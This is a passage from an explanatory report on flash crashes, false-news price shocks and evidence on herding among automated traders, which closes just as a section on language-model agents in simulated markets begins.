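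Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, attribute part of the damage to broken links between markets. When arbitrage works, a large seller of futures indirectly reaches buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell something equivalent elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in one market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that the two researchers found that price differences between exchanges for the same or equivalent investments became unusually large before the crash, both between the E-Mini and SPY and for the 31 index stocks that crashed most heavily.

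Yueshen adds in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-Mini for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. Arbitrageurs normally close such a gap almost at once. The two researchers estimate that selling into this disconnected market cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2–6% of the value of its order.

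Unlike the seller's size, this explanation accounts for why the E-Mini recovered more slowly than SPY and why the stocks crashed in a particular order. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also found that the splitting of trading across many exchanges helped explain the extreme price moves.

Broken links explain the main fall in futures less convincingly. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were still buying the E-Mini and selling SPY or shares just before the pause, and SPY fell at least as far as the E-Mini, as it should if the links were working. Price differences between exchanges might also be an early sign of buyers leaving, with no effect of their own. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

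In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by posting orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. On the day of the crash, he had posted orders to sell about $200 million of E-Minis, and his program changed them 19,000 times. The CFTC concluded that he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between orders to buy and sell. His orders might explain why buyers were already cautious, since the order book showed selling pressure that was not real.

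Sarao's orders do much less to explain the collapse itself. According to the charges, he cancelled the last of them at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods since 2009 without causing a crash of this size. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating its conclusion that the futures market had not caused the flash crash.

### Shared strategies, thin hours and forced sales

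Three other crashes involved different signals and ran at very different speeds.

| Event | Fall | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini, 6 May 2010 | Over 5% | Four and a half minutes | Nearly all within 25 minutes |
| Quantitative share funds, August 2007 | 6.9% in a simulated strategy | Three trading days | Most of it on the fourth day |
| Sterling against the dollar, 7 October 2016 | About 9% | About a minute | Much of it within about ten minutes |
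| Bitcoin, 10 October 2025 | About 14% | Most of it in half an hour | About half within three hours |

In August 2007, several funds that chose shares by formula suffered heavy losses in the same week. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no records of the funds' trades, so they used past prices to test a simple rule of the kind such funds followed, which buys shares that have just done badly and bets against those that have just done well. The rule lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.9% on the 10th. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple its positions would have lost about 27% in three days. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days, so the losses did not at first show in the index.

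Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund needed cash, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments, and quickly closed its positions by selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had bet against. Other funds with similar positions then lost money on both kinds of position, and some cut their own. The shared signal was these losses, which all the funds calculated from the same prices. People made many of the decisions to sell, which helps explain why this loop took days. The account remains a hypothesis because a simulated strategy can show that prices moved as forced selling would have moved them, but it cannot identify the seller.

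Sterling fell just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few people were trading it. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, found no single cause. The staff on duty at that hour had less experience of trading sterling and lower limits on the risks they could take. Several kinds of trader also had to sell as the price fell. Some had placed stop-loss orders, and others had sold options that protected the buyer against a fall. A dealer who has sold these options owes more as sterling drops, and can offset this by selling more sterling.

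These rules apply at all hours, but in the middle of a London afternoon there would have been far more buyers to absorb the sales. The time of day raised the loop gain because each sale moved the price more. A sharp move also caused the exchange to pause sterling futures, which removed a signal many traders relied on. Some firms that used futures prices to set their bids then stopped bidding elsewhere.

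Bitcoin was already falling on 10 October 2025 when President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and it then dropped much faster. Over 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that customers had built with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass. Customers lost much less than that, because the figure is the full size of the positions. The true total of closed positions may be higher, because some exchanges report only part of their forced sales.

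An exchange closes such a position automatically when the customer's own money falls below a set fraction of the position's value. The exchange applies the same rule to every customer, and all customers with the same contract depend on the same price. Under the buffer formula from Novotny's model, a customer with a position worth ten times their own money, on an exchange that required 1%, would have lost the position after a fall of 9.1%. A customer with a position worth five times their own money would have kept it through a fall of up to 19%. A 14% drop was therefore enough to close the first customer's position but not the second's, unless the second had used another falling cryptocurrency as collateral.

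Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had a separate problem with how it valued collateral. Its customers could borrow against USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and Binance valued the token at the price on its own exchange. That price fell to about 65 cents while USDe stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. This drop alone made customers appear to have too little collateral, so the exchange sold their holdings. If Binance had used prices from several exchanges, it would have seen that the token had kept most of its value.

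Some commentators blamed this flaw for the whole crash. Binance replied that the broader market hit its low at 21:20–21:21 UTC, while the extreme fall in USDe came after 21:36. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the price records can check the times. If the times are correct, the faulty valuation could have added to losses after the low but not caused the main fall. Binance paid affected customers about $283 million.

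### Crashes are a biased sample

The order of events can rule out some causes, as it did with USDe. Working out how likely a crash was beforehand is much harder, because investigators mostly reconstruct the days when one happened. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, searched bitcoin futures prices from June 2020 to December 2024 for falls of more than 3% within five minutes. They kept 66 events, of which 43 recovered at least half of the fall. Heavy borrowing and automatic selling are also present on many days when nothing goes wrong, but the sample contains only crashes and other steep falls, so it cannot show how many such days there were.

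Pham and colleagues also collected calm periods for comparison, but they concluded that past data could not separate the causes. Heavy selling, borrowing, traders' holdings and outside news tend to change together, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The fund company's two large sales are hard to compare for the same reason. The earlier sale used programs that considered price and time and did not cause a comparable crash, which suggests that the selling rule mattered. But the May 2010 sale took place in a far more fragile market, and two sales are too few to show how much of the difference came from the rule and how much from the market.

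Records can also omit important participants. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within two weeks of the crash and their full report after almost five months, but prosecutors did not charge Sarao until 2015. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used cover only completed trades, so they leave out orders that a spoofer cancels before anyone accepts them. They also do not show when a market maker withdrew a bid, the action that matters most in several of these explanations.

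An exchange could add near misses to this evidence by searching its records for other days when a large program sold in proportion to volume while bids were scarce, and comparing how the price responded. If the price stayed stable on most of those days, the selling rule would be less dangerous than the events of May 2010 suggest. An exchange that kept every posted and cancelled order could also check whether buyers left before or after the price fell.

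## What happens when the shared signal is wrong

False news lets researchers separate the effect of a signal from the effect of the event it reports, which is seldom possible with crash records. Traders who believe a false report may be sensible to sell, since a real bankruptcy or bombing would justify lower prices. A large price move can therefore mean that many traders believed the report, that their orders pushed the price further than the report justified, or both.

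### The hacked tweet of 23 April 2013

Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07:50 p.m. Eastern time that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Users retweeted the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World. The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon* reports that the S&P 500 fell by 0.9%, temporarily losing about $136 billion in value. Oil prices and US bond yields also fell, according to WatersTechnology's *2013 Review*.

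The news agency and the White House denied the tweeted report within minutes. According to the blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, the E-Mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash, fell about 16 points in two to three minutes and was back at its earlier level within six minutes of the tweet.

### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

Twelve years later, a false headline caused a much larger price move, this time upwards. Shares had been falling since President Trump announced tariffs on US trading partners on 2 April. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide. According to a headline that then began to circulate, Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every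 country except China. The times below come from *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) and *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* (Wealth Professional).

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 begins a ten-minute rise that adds $2.4 trillion to its value |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an account on X with about 700 followers, posts the headline |
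| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers, posts it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | A presenter on the business channel CNBC reads it out |
| 10:18 | CNBC shows it on screen, and the index starts to fall |
| 10:20 | Reuters reports it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls it fake |
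| 10:41 | The index has lost $2.5 trillion since 10:18 |

Fortune (2025) put the rise at over 7%. Nobody has established where the headline came from. Hammer Capital said trading desks had begun sending it out at 10:09, so professionals may have seen it before it appeared on X.

This headline became part of a feedback loop because traders' buying helped it spread. The person behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they could not find the story on the main newswires. They posted it anyway because the market had already risen by 4.5%, which they took as a sign that the headline was reliable. CNBC's presenters mentioned the headline while trying to explain the rally, and Reuters then relied on CNBC. An agent programmed to wait for a second source or a confirming price move would have had both by 10:20, even though every report came from the same unsourced claim.

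The index peaked 15 minutes before the first official denial, so some traders must have started selling for another reason, perhaps the early warnings that nobody had confirmed the story. This episode is also harder to interpret than the 2013 tweet, because Trump announced a real 90-day delay to some of the tariffs on all countries except China on 9 April. Buyers who thought a pause was likely were only two days early.

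### Emulex and United Airlines

False news about a single company can sharply lower its share price. On 25 August 2000, a former employee of Internet Wire, a press release distributor, used its service to publish a fake release about Emulex, a maker of equipment for data-storage networks. The release falsely claimed that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. Financial news services repeated the story, and Emulex shares lost more than half their value in about a quarter of an hour before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. The shares recovered most of the loss the same day. The forger had bet that the price would fall and made money on the bet.

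The United Airlines episode of 2008 began by accident. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) traces it to a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of the airline's parent company. On Sunday 7 September, the article appeared in a Florida newspaper's online list of its most viewed business stories, apparently without a date. A Google program found it and added it to Google News. At about 10:53 the next morning, an employee of a financial information company posted a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional traders.

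United's shares were then trading at $11.85. They began to plunge at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, about 76% below the previous day's close. The price had returned to around $8 by the time Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07, before United's denial appeared on Bloomberg at 11:16. Some buyers may have noticed that the article was old, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents. Others may have thought $3 was too low.

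Trading resumed at 12:30 with the shares near $11.25, but they closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day. Part of that loss came before the false news, when the shares slipped from $12.30. The close was about 8% below $11.85, the price just before the plunge.

To estimate how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues measured how United's shares had moved with the S&P 500, an index of airline shares and the price of oil over the previous six months. They then used those relationships to predict what the price would have been without the false report. Over the rest of that week, the shares traded an average of 19% below the predicted price, and they did not reach it until 16 September.

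This delay is puzzling because everyone could know by Monday afternoon that the bankruptcy was six years old. The researchers tested several explanations. If traders had abandoned the stock, volume should have been low and trading expensive, but volume was higher than expected and the gap between bid and ask prices soon returned to normal. If investors had come to distrust information about United, its shares should have been unusually volatile after the first day, but they were not. The bank Lehman Brothers was also close to collapse that week, but adding a measure of banks' health to the model barely changed the result. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise* (2011), by the same researchers, leaves the delay unexplained.

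Their model explains only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, so other company news could account for part of the gap. However, shares in four other large US airlines also fell, by 26–32% at worst, although the article was not about them. Those shares closed 2.5–5.3% down and, like United's, took days to return to their predicted prices. Traders may have inferred that the whole industry was in trouble, or programs that trade airline shares as a group could have spread the fall, but the prices alone do not show which happened.

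### Why the hoaxes cannot separate machines from people

After the 2013 tweet, many commentators blamed computers. A blog post on the Scientific American website cited a Wall Street Journal report that programs scanning news feeds had treated the tweet as true. Eric Hunsader, who ran the data firm Nanex, disagreed. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports his finding that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds. He concluded that people probably made the first trades and that programs trained to follow the market then joined in.

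The 15-second gap is good evidence against programs that sell the instant they detect a word like "explosion". It is weaker evidence against automated reading in general, because a program that waited for a certain number of retweets would also take several seconds. After the first trades, every trader can see both the tweet and the falling price, so a sale one minute later might come from a person who read the tweet, a program that scanned it, or a program that reacted only to the price. Even a complete list of sellers would not show what each was responding to.

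To tell these apart, researchers would need cases in which people and machines received different information about the same event. Experimenters can approximate such cases by replaying such hoaxes to language models. Mistakes by a news-reading program produced thousands of these cases in real markets.

### Mistakes in a machine-read news feed

RavenPack's software reads every article on the Dow Jones Newswire and sends customers, including hedge funds, a set of scores about 0.3 seconds later. One score rates from 0 to 100 how relevant the article is to each company it mentions. Another indicates whether the news is good or bad. RavenPack advises customers to ignore articles that score below 90 for relevance, such as a takeover story that names a bank only as an adviser.

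When RavenPack improved its software, it also applied the new version to old articles. *First to “Read” the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) therefore compares the scores traders received at the time with later and presumably better ones. The two versions agreed on most relevant articles. The old version missed some articles that the new version rated highly relevant, either scoring them below 90 or not linking them to the company at all. It also produced false alarms, which were articles that only the old version rated highly relevant.

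The missed articles show what happens when news arrives without a machine-readable alert. People could still read them on the newswire, but programs that relied on RavenPack received no signal to trade on. The researchers compared 7,342 missed articles with 314,570 that the old version had flagged correctly, all published between April 2009, when the service began, and September 2012. They focused on the first five seconds after publication, which they considered too short for a person to read an article and trade on it.

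| Measure | Average for all these articles | Extra effect of a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of two-minute price movement in the first five seconds | 13.2% | 1.3 percentage points |
| Share of two-minute trading volume in the first five seconds | 5.8% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Price move in the direction of the news after five seconds | 0.006% | 0.0045% |

The flag made prices respond about 10% faster by the first measure. It also made trading more expensive in the first five seconds, probably because market makers became wary of traders who had received the news before them. The estimate implies that the cost of trading immediately rose by about 5%, assuming it would otherwise have stayed the same.

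Von Beschwitz and colleagues checked whether the articles the old software missed were less important anyway. They used articles from February 2004 to March 2009, before any customer received the scores. In that period, the flagged and missed articles moved prices by similar amounts over two minutes, and the speed of the response did not differ significantly. The difference appeared only once traders could buy the feed.

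The false alarms are more like the hoaxes, since the programs received a signal to trade that the article did not justify. These articles still had some relevance, so the researchers compared them with false alarms from before the service began. Once the service was running, prices moved an extra 0.0056% in the direction of the score within five seconds. They began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of the initial move was gone after two minutes. The estimated reversal was slightly larger than the extra move but not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for the overreaction than for the full correction.

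These effects are tiny. The extra move is about half a cent on a $100 share, and the fall after the 2013 tweet was about 160 times as large. Von Beschwitz and colleagues also describe the distortions as small and quickly corrected in the version they published in 2020. But RavenPack's mistakes were mostly about whether a routine article mattered to a particular company, and a false report of a bombing is a much stronger signal. The study also covers only one feed. If a rival service or a trading firm's own software correctly read an article that RavenPack missed, programs would have traded on it anyway, and the comparison would understate the overall effect of machine reading.

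The study therefore isolates part of the machine reaction by showing that the score itself moved prices, whatever the article contained, before people could have read the text. It cannot show who corrected the mistakes. Von Beschwitz and colleagues attribute the reversal to human readers, because 30 seconds is about how long a fast trader would need. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics* points out that a better program could also easily profit from the error in that time. The study also cannot separate the effects, in the first five seconds, of programs that used the score and programs that followed the resulting price.

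### What decides the damage

The United article was online for the first 80 minutes of Monday's trading without causing a collapse. The shares plunged about four minutes after the summary appeared on Bloomberg's service. A false report therefore seems to do most harm once it reaches people and programs that trade quickly, and a count of its readers may not show whether it has. In 2025, the market began to rise before the first known post, which came from an account with 700 followers.

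Readers also have to believe the report. The 2013 tweet came from a trusted news agency, and the tariff headline named an official who had answered a question about a pause that morning. Most fake news has less effect than these two reports did. The research survey *Investigating Online Financial Misinformation and Its Consequences* (2023) reports that fake articles cause smaller price moves and less extra trading than genuine ones. The famous hoaxes are not representative, because few people remember the ones that traders ignored.

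An error can do more damage when it comes from a source with a good record. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices responded more strongly to RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had recently been more accurate. An improvement of one standard deviation in past accuracy increased the effect by 57–100%, depending on how they grouped the industries. Relying more on an accurate source makes sense for each trader, but it means that many agents would be ready to act on that source's rare errors. The effect was greatest for press releases, and in a 2018 version of the paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret. Automated readers would therefore be particularly responsive to a fake press release like the one about Emulex.

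The same error should move prices more in less liquid markets. The hoaxes fit this prediction but do not test it well. United, worth only about $1.6 billion, fell by 76%, while the whole S&P 500 fell by 0.9% in 2013, but the false reports also differed in severity. A bankruptcy can make a company's shares almost worthless, and an attack on the White House would not do that to the entire market. There is better evidence that liquidity can fall just as the news arrives. Hunsader told Gandel that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds in 2013, a faster drop than in the 2010 crash. The higher trading costs after RavenPack's alerts suggest that this happens on a small scale every day.

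A quick denial limits how long a false price lasts, but checking a report takes time. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, said in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* that it is often hard to find where a claim started. The denial came within minutes in 2013, when the news agency knew it had not written the tweet, but took more than 20 minutes in 2025. Even a denial within minutes can be too late for some traders. United's shares fell from $11.85 to $3.00 in three minutes. The automatic price bands that US exchanges have since adopted might now interrupt such a fall, but a correction could not return shares that an investor's stop-loss order had already sold at the bottom.

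## What trading records show about automated herding

Researchers have studied millions of trades to find out how often automated traders act alike on ordinary days and whether this usually does harm. Their records show either whether a person or a program placed each order, or which firm did. Much of the work relies on how the price moves afterwards. When programs buy together, the price should rise and stay up if they are acting on correct information, but soon fall back if their buying pushed it too high.

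### Who traded with whom in currencies

EBS, an electronic market on which banks and hedge funds trade currencies, began to admit trading programs in 2003. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2013) studied its trading between euros, dollars and yen from 2003 to the end of 2007. By the end of that period, a program was on at least one side of nearly 60% of euro-dollar trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading. The records show how much people and programs bought and sold each minute, but not which firm ran a program or what rules it followed.

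The researchers used records of who traded with whom to infer how similarly the programs traded. Two programs that are both buying euros cannot trade with each other, so programs that act alike must trade mostly with people. In the example below, programs post 40% of the accepted offers and do 40% of the accepting. If the pairing is random, 16% of trades are between two programs. The last column shows what might happen if programs often send the same orders.

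| Posted the offer | Accepted it | Random pairing | Programs acting alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 36% | 28% |
| Person | Program | 24% | 32% |
| Program | Person | 24% | 32% |
| Program | Program | 16% | 8% |

To measure this, Chaboud and colleagues counted the trades that programs accepted, and divided the number made with people by the number made with other programs. They then divided this ratio by the same ratio for trades that people accepted. Random pairing gives (24/16)/(36/24), which is 1, and the last column gives (32/8)/(28/32), or about 4.6. In the real data, the figure was above 1 on more than 95% of days for all three currency pairs.

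Trades between people also become rarer in the last column, so a high figure could mean that people act alike. Chaboud and colleagues think it more likely that programs do. The figure was highest for euro-yen, where traders told them that many early programs used the same strategy, triangular arbitrage. If a euro costs $1.50 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 150 yen. A program that finds a euro for 149 yen can buy it, sell it for dollars and exchange the dollars for 150 yen. When many programs do this at once, they push the price of a euro back towards 150 yen.

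Such gaps became much rarer as programs spread. Gaps offering a profit of at least 0.01% existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time by the end of 2007. When the similarity of the programs' actions rose by one standard deviation, the estimated time with any profitable gap fell by 1.5 seconds per minute. That estimate is probably too large to take literally, because a minute typically had only one or two such seconds, but it suggests that acting alike helped programs correct prices sooner.

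Chaboud and colleagues found no sign that similarity among trading programs made prices overshoot. They measured overshooting by how well each five-second price change predicted the next, and this had no statistically significant relationship with how alike the programs were. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that a typical monthly rise in programs' share of trading would lower the euro's annual volatility against the dollar from 6.82% to 6.72%, but most of their estimates of this effect were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

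### Fast firms and banks in London

The currency records put all programs into one group, so they cannot show whether one firm's trades follow another's. UK regulators have records that name the firm behind each trade. *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (Benos, Brugler and colleagues, 2016) uses these records to compare ten high-frequency firms with the ten largest investment banks. The sample covers 25 million trades in the shares of 92 large companies on the London Stock Exchange between September and December 2012.

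When one fast firm bought, others tended to buy in the trades immediately afterwards. The estimates imply that if each of the ten fast firms had just bought 100 shares, the group would buy about 50 more in the next trade. Banks' trades showed little of this pattern. The fast firms also tended to build up and reduce their holdings of a share together, whereas when one bank bought, others tended to sell.

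As Benos and colleagues acknowledge, the order of trades cannot show whether firms are copying each other or responding to the same information, since that information may reach them at slightly different times. They therefore looked at prices, and counted how many firms in each group were mainly buying or mainly selling in each minute. With the amount traded held constant, two more fast firms on the buying side was associated with a price rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in that minute. The price did not fall back over the next five minutes. When banks bought together, the price also rose, but then partly fell back.

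Benos and colleagues conclude that the fast firms were acting on the same correct information. The price might instead have stayed up because other traders followed the fast firms and kept buying, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rest of the market did tend to trade in the same direction afterwards, but it followed the banks' trades even more strongly, and the banks' effect on prices still partly reversed. The five-minute limit is a bigger weakness, because the method would miss an overreaction that took an hour to correct.

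### Similar strategies in Canada

Programs can act alike even when some are buying and others are selling. *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2017) identifies 31 high-frequency firms in Canadian regulatory records. Together, these firms accounted for 46% of the trading in 52 large companies' shares. The sample covers 30 days between June 2010 and March 2011: the ten best days for the share index, the ten worst and the ten on which it moved least.

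Boehmer and colleagues counted the orders and cancellations that each firm sent in each share every second. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds patterns common to many series, to look for firms that were busy at the same times in the same shares. Fourteen of the firms fitted at least one of three patterns and together sent 96% of all messages from high-frequency firms. The patterns resembled arbitrage between exchanges, market making and short-term bets on the direction of prices, although the researchers stress that these labels are only suggestive.

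Boehmer, Li and Saar found that most shares were less volatile over intervals of seconds when the high-frequency trading firms in a group behaved more alike, although they had expected that similar strategies might make prices less stable. The relationship was strongest for the market-making group. One explanation is competition. If several market makers react to the same news, they update their bids and asks sooner, and each has to offer better prices to win trades. An earlier version of the paper, *Correlated High-Frequency Trading* (2015), also found no evidence that competition between these firms created a shared source of risk in share returns.

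This is limited evidence about herding. The measure records how active firms are, so two firms can count as similar even when one is buying and the other is selling. Boehmer and colleagues report much less similarity when they compare each firm's buying minus its selling. Their sample also contains no crash. The shares fell by an average of only 1.72% on the ten worst days, and the researchers warn that their conclusion may not hold in an event like the 2010 crash.

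Studies of competition between high-frequency firms also differ on its effects. Boehmer and colleagues cite Brogaard and Garriott, who found that liquidity on a Canadian trading system improved when a high-frequency firm entered the market for a share. They also cite a 2013 version of Breckenfelder's *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality* (2019), which found that liquidity in Stockholm worsened when such firms entered and improved when they left.

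### One share or many at once

Large price moves are a better test of whether fast firms will buy when others are rushing to sell. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) examined the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. A US trading day has 2,340 ten-second periods, so a share has about two such moves a day on average, though they probably cluster on turbulent days.

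Brogaard and colleagues found that when a single share moved sharply, high-frequency firms on balance supplied liquidity, for example by buying when other traders were selling heavily. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. The researchers found little evidence that the firms caused the moves in either case.

FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* reports that an early version of the study used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009. It found that fast firms trading single shares normally took more liquidity than they supplied, but supplied more than they took during price jumps. In that version, Brogaard, Riordan and colleagues (2014) reported that the firms were particularly active in supplying liquidity when the new price turned out to be permanent. A firm that buys during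 a permanent fall cannot count on a rebound to make a profit.

Limits on risk may explain why this support disappears when many shares fall together. Suppose a firm holds $1 million of each of 50 shares, and each share typically moves by 1% over some period. If the shares move independently, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the firm typically gains or loses about $71,000. If they all move together, it typically gains or loses $500,000. A firm that could easily absorb a fall in one share may therefore have to sell when all 50 fall, to stay within its limits.

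Fast firms can also change sides during a single large sale. Benos and colleagues discuss two studies, by Korajczyk and Murphy and by van Kervel and Menkveld, in which high-frequency firms first took the other side of a large investor's order. The firms began trading in the same direction as the investor after about 15 minutes in the first study and two hours in the second, which made the rest of the order much more expensive. If fast firms tend to act together, a large seller may find many buyers at first and then almost none.

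### Crashes that last about a second

Some price moves are over before a person could react. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 of them in US shares between January 2006 and February 2011, according to Gizmodo, or about 14 per trading day. In each, the price changed at least ten times in the same direction and moved by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues attributed these moves to a form of herding, arguing that a program has few possible strategies at such speeds, so many programs adopt the same one and trade as a crowd.

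Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had already proposed a different cause. They examined all mini flash crashes in the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011, and traced them to the way trade is split between exchanges and to the rules for sending orders. US exchanges normally may not fill a sell order below the best bid on another exchange. A trader can avoid the delay this causes by using an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange fills immediately from its own order book. The trader must also send orders to any other exchange whose best bid is higher, but the rules do not protect the lower bids on that exchange.

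Suppose exchange A has a bid for 1,000 shares at $10.00 and a dozen smaller bids, at prices descending to $9.90, that total another 1,000 shares. Exchange B has bids for 100 shares at $9.99 and 5,000 at $9.98. A trader who wants to sell 2,100 shares at once sends 100 to B, filling its best bid, and 2,000 to A. The price on A falls by 1% in a dozen steps, although buyers on B would have paid $9.98. This drop would meet the definition of a sub-second crash, but it involves only one seller and no feedback loop.

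The evidence in a more recent study also favors thin order books over crowds of programs as the explanation. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 526 events of the same kind in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US shares. The 2021 total includes 444 in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy. Most events happened soon after regular trading began or ended, when order books are often thin. The gap between the best bid and ask also tended to widen before an event, and the largest jumps usually followed relatively little trading.

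Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of liquidity explain these patterns better than chains of reactions do. They also cite their group's earlier finding that a single large order triggered 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008. However, their data do not identify the traders or show every cancelled bid. If many programs cancelled their bids in response to the same signal, herding would have thinned the order book, even though the final sale came from one trader.

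In most of these events, the price stayed close to its new level over the next few trades, although some prices returned almost fully. Those without a quick recovery are not flash crashes in the usual sense. The large number of events is not evidence that they do much damage, because each affected one stock for about a second, while the 2010 crash affected most of the market for several minutes.

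Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010 and found that during extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, high-frequency firms traded in the direction of the crash and made it worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. They say this contradicts the findings of Brogaard and colleagues, who studied the same exchange in much the same years. The results may differ because the two studies measured periods of different lengths. A firm that sells for one second and then buys for nine could worsen a 1.5-second crash and still supply liquidity over ten seconds.

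### Correct information and common shocks

Most of these results fit the explanation that fast programs often react alike because they receive the same correct information, and that this moves prices to the right level sooner. In this explanation, the danger comes from shocks that hit many markets at once, because the firms that would normally buy are then losing money on many positions and may have to sell too. Buyers' limited capacity also mattered in 2010, when high-frequency traders could hold only a small fraction of the contracts that the fund company was selling.

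If this is right, similar programs are a poor warning sign by themselves. Regulators would also need to know how much the traders on the other side could still buy, and whether the same shock would affect them too. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) provide some support for the first part of this account in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, where they found that fast firms generally traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, even on the most volatile days.

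Currency trading on 16 August 2007 fits less well. The dollar fell sharply against the yen at about 6 a.m. and again at about noon, New York time. In the earlier version of their paper, Chaboud and colleagues show that programs as a group were selling dollars heavily at both times, mostly to people. The buying and selling that people initiated nearly cancelled out. After the noon fall, people began to buy dollars and the price partly recovered, which suggests that the programs had helped push it too far.

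Many traders had borrowed yen at low interest rates to invest in other currencies, and that day they rushed to buy yen and repay the loans. This was a common shock, consistent with the account, but the programs' shared reaction did not simply bring the price to its correct level. It is also unclear how much the programs mattered, because the yen rose about 7% against the dollar in one day in October 1998, when traders unwound similar positions and programs could not yet trade on EBS.

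The banks in London had the staff and money to obtain good information, yet prices partly reversed after they traded in the same direction. Traders who act alike are therefore not necessarily right, and the high-frequency firms' record may depend on what those particular firms do. False alarms in RavenPack's news scores led to the same kind of brief overreaction among trading programs. Desagre and colleagues' results also suggest that fast firms can worsen a fall in a single share even without a shock to the wider market.

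Averages can hide such cases. The London sample has 80 trading days, so one day of harmful herding would make up just over 1% of the data. In the abstract of the published paper, Chaboud and colleagues (2014) say that correlated strategies did not harm the market, "at least not on average". The 2013 version analyses only trading between 3 a.m. and 11 a.m. New York time, so it leaves out the noon fall on 16 August. Benos and colleagues leave out the first and last five minutes of each day, although sub-second crashes in US shares are most common around the start and end of regular trading. Records of completed trades also have a gap whenever an exchange halts trading, which may be when traders are most eager to sell.

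The labels are coarse too. On EBS, a "computer" might be a hedge fund's arbitrage program or a bank's tool for splitting up a customer's order. In the London data, a bank's high-frequency desk counts as part of the bank, because all the bank's trades carry the same name. This could make the two groups look more alike than they are, or hide herding among desks that use similar programs.

The samples also come from fast programs that follow rules, not from language models. A high-frequency firm that is usually wrong loses its own money and is unlikely to last, which may help explain why the London firms tended to be right together. Retail customers whose agents run on the same language model have not been selected in this way. Their agents would also usually read the news after faster programs had moved the price. If thousands of them then bought together, their trades would be less likely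 to bring new information to the market, and the price might fall back as it did after the banks' trades.

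## How AI agents behave in experiments and simulated markets

Experimenters can test whether language models react alike by giving several of them the same information and comparing their decisions. They can also let agents trade in a simulated market, where the experimenters set the asset's true value and measure how much the price differs from it.

### Copying in the laboratory

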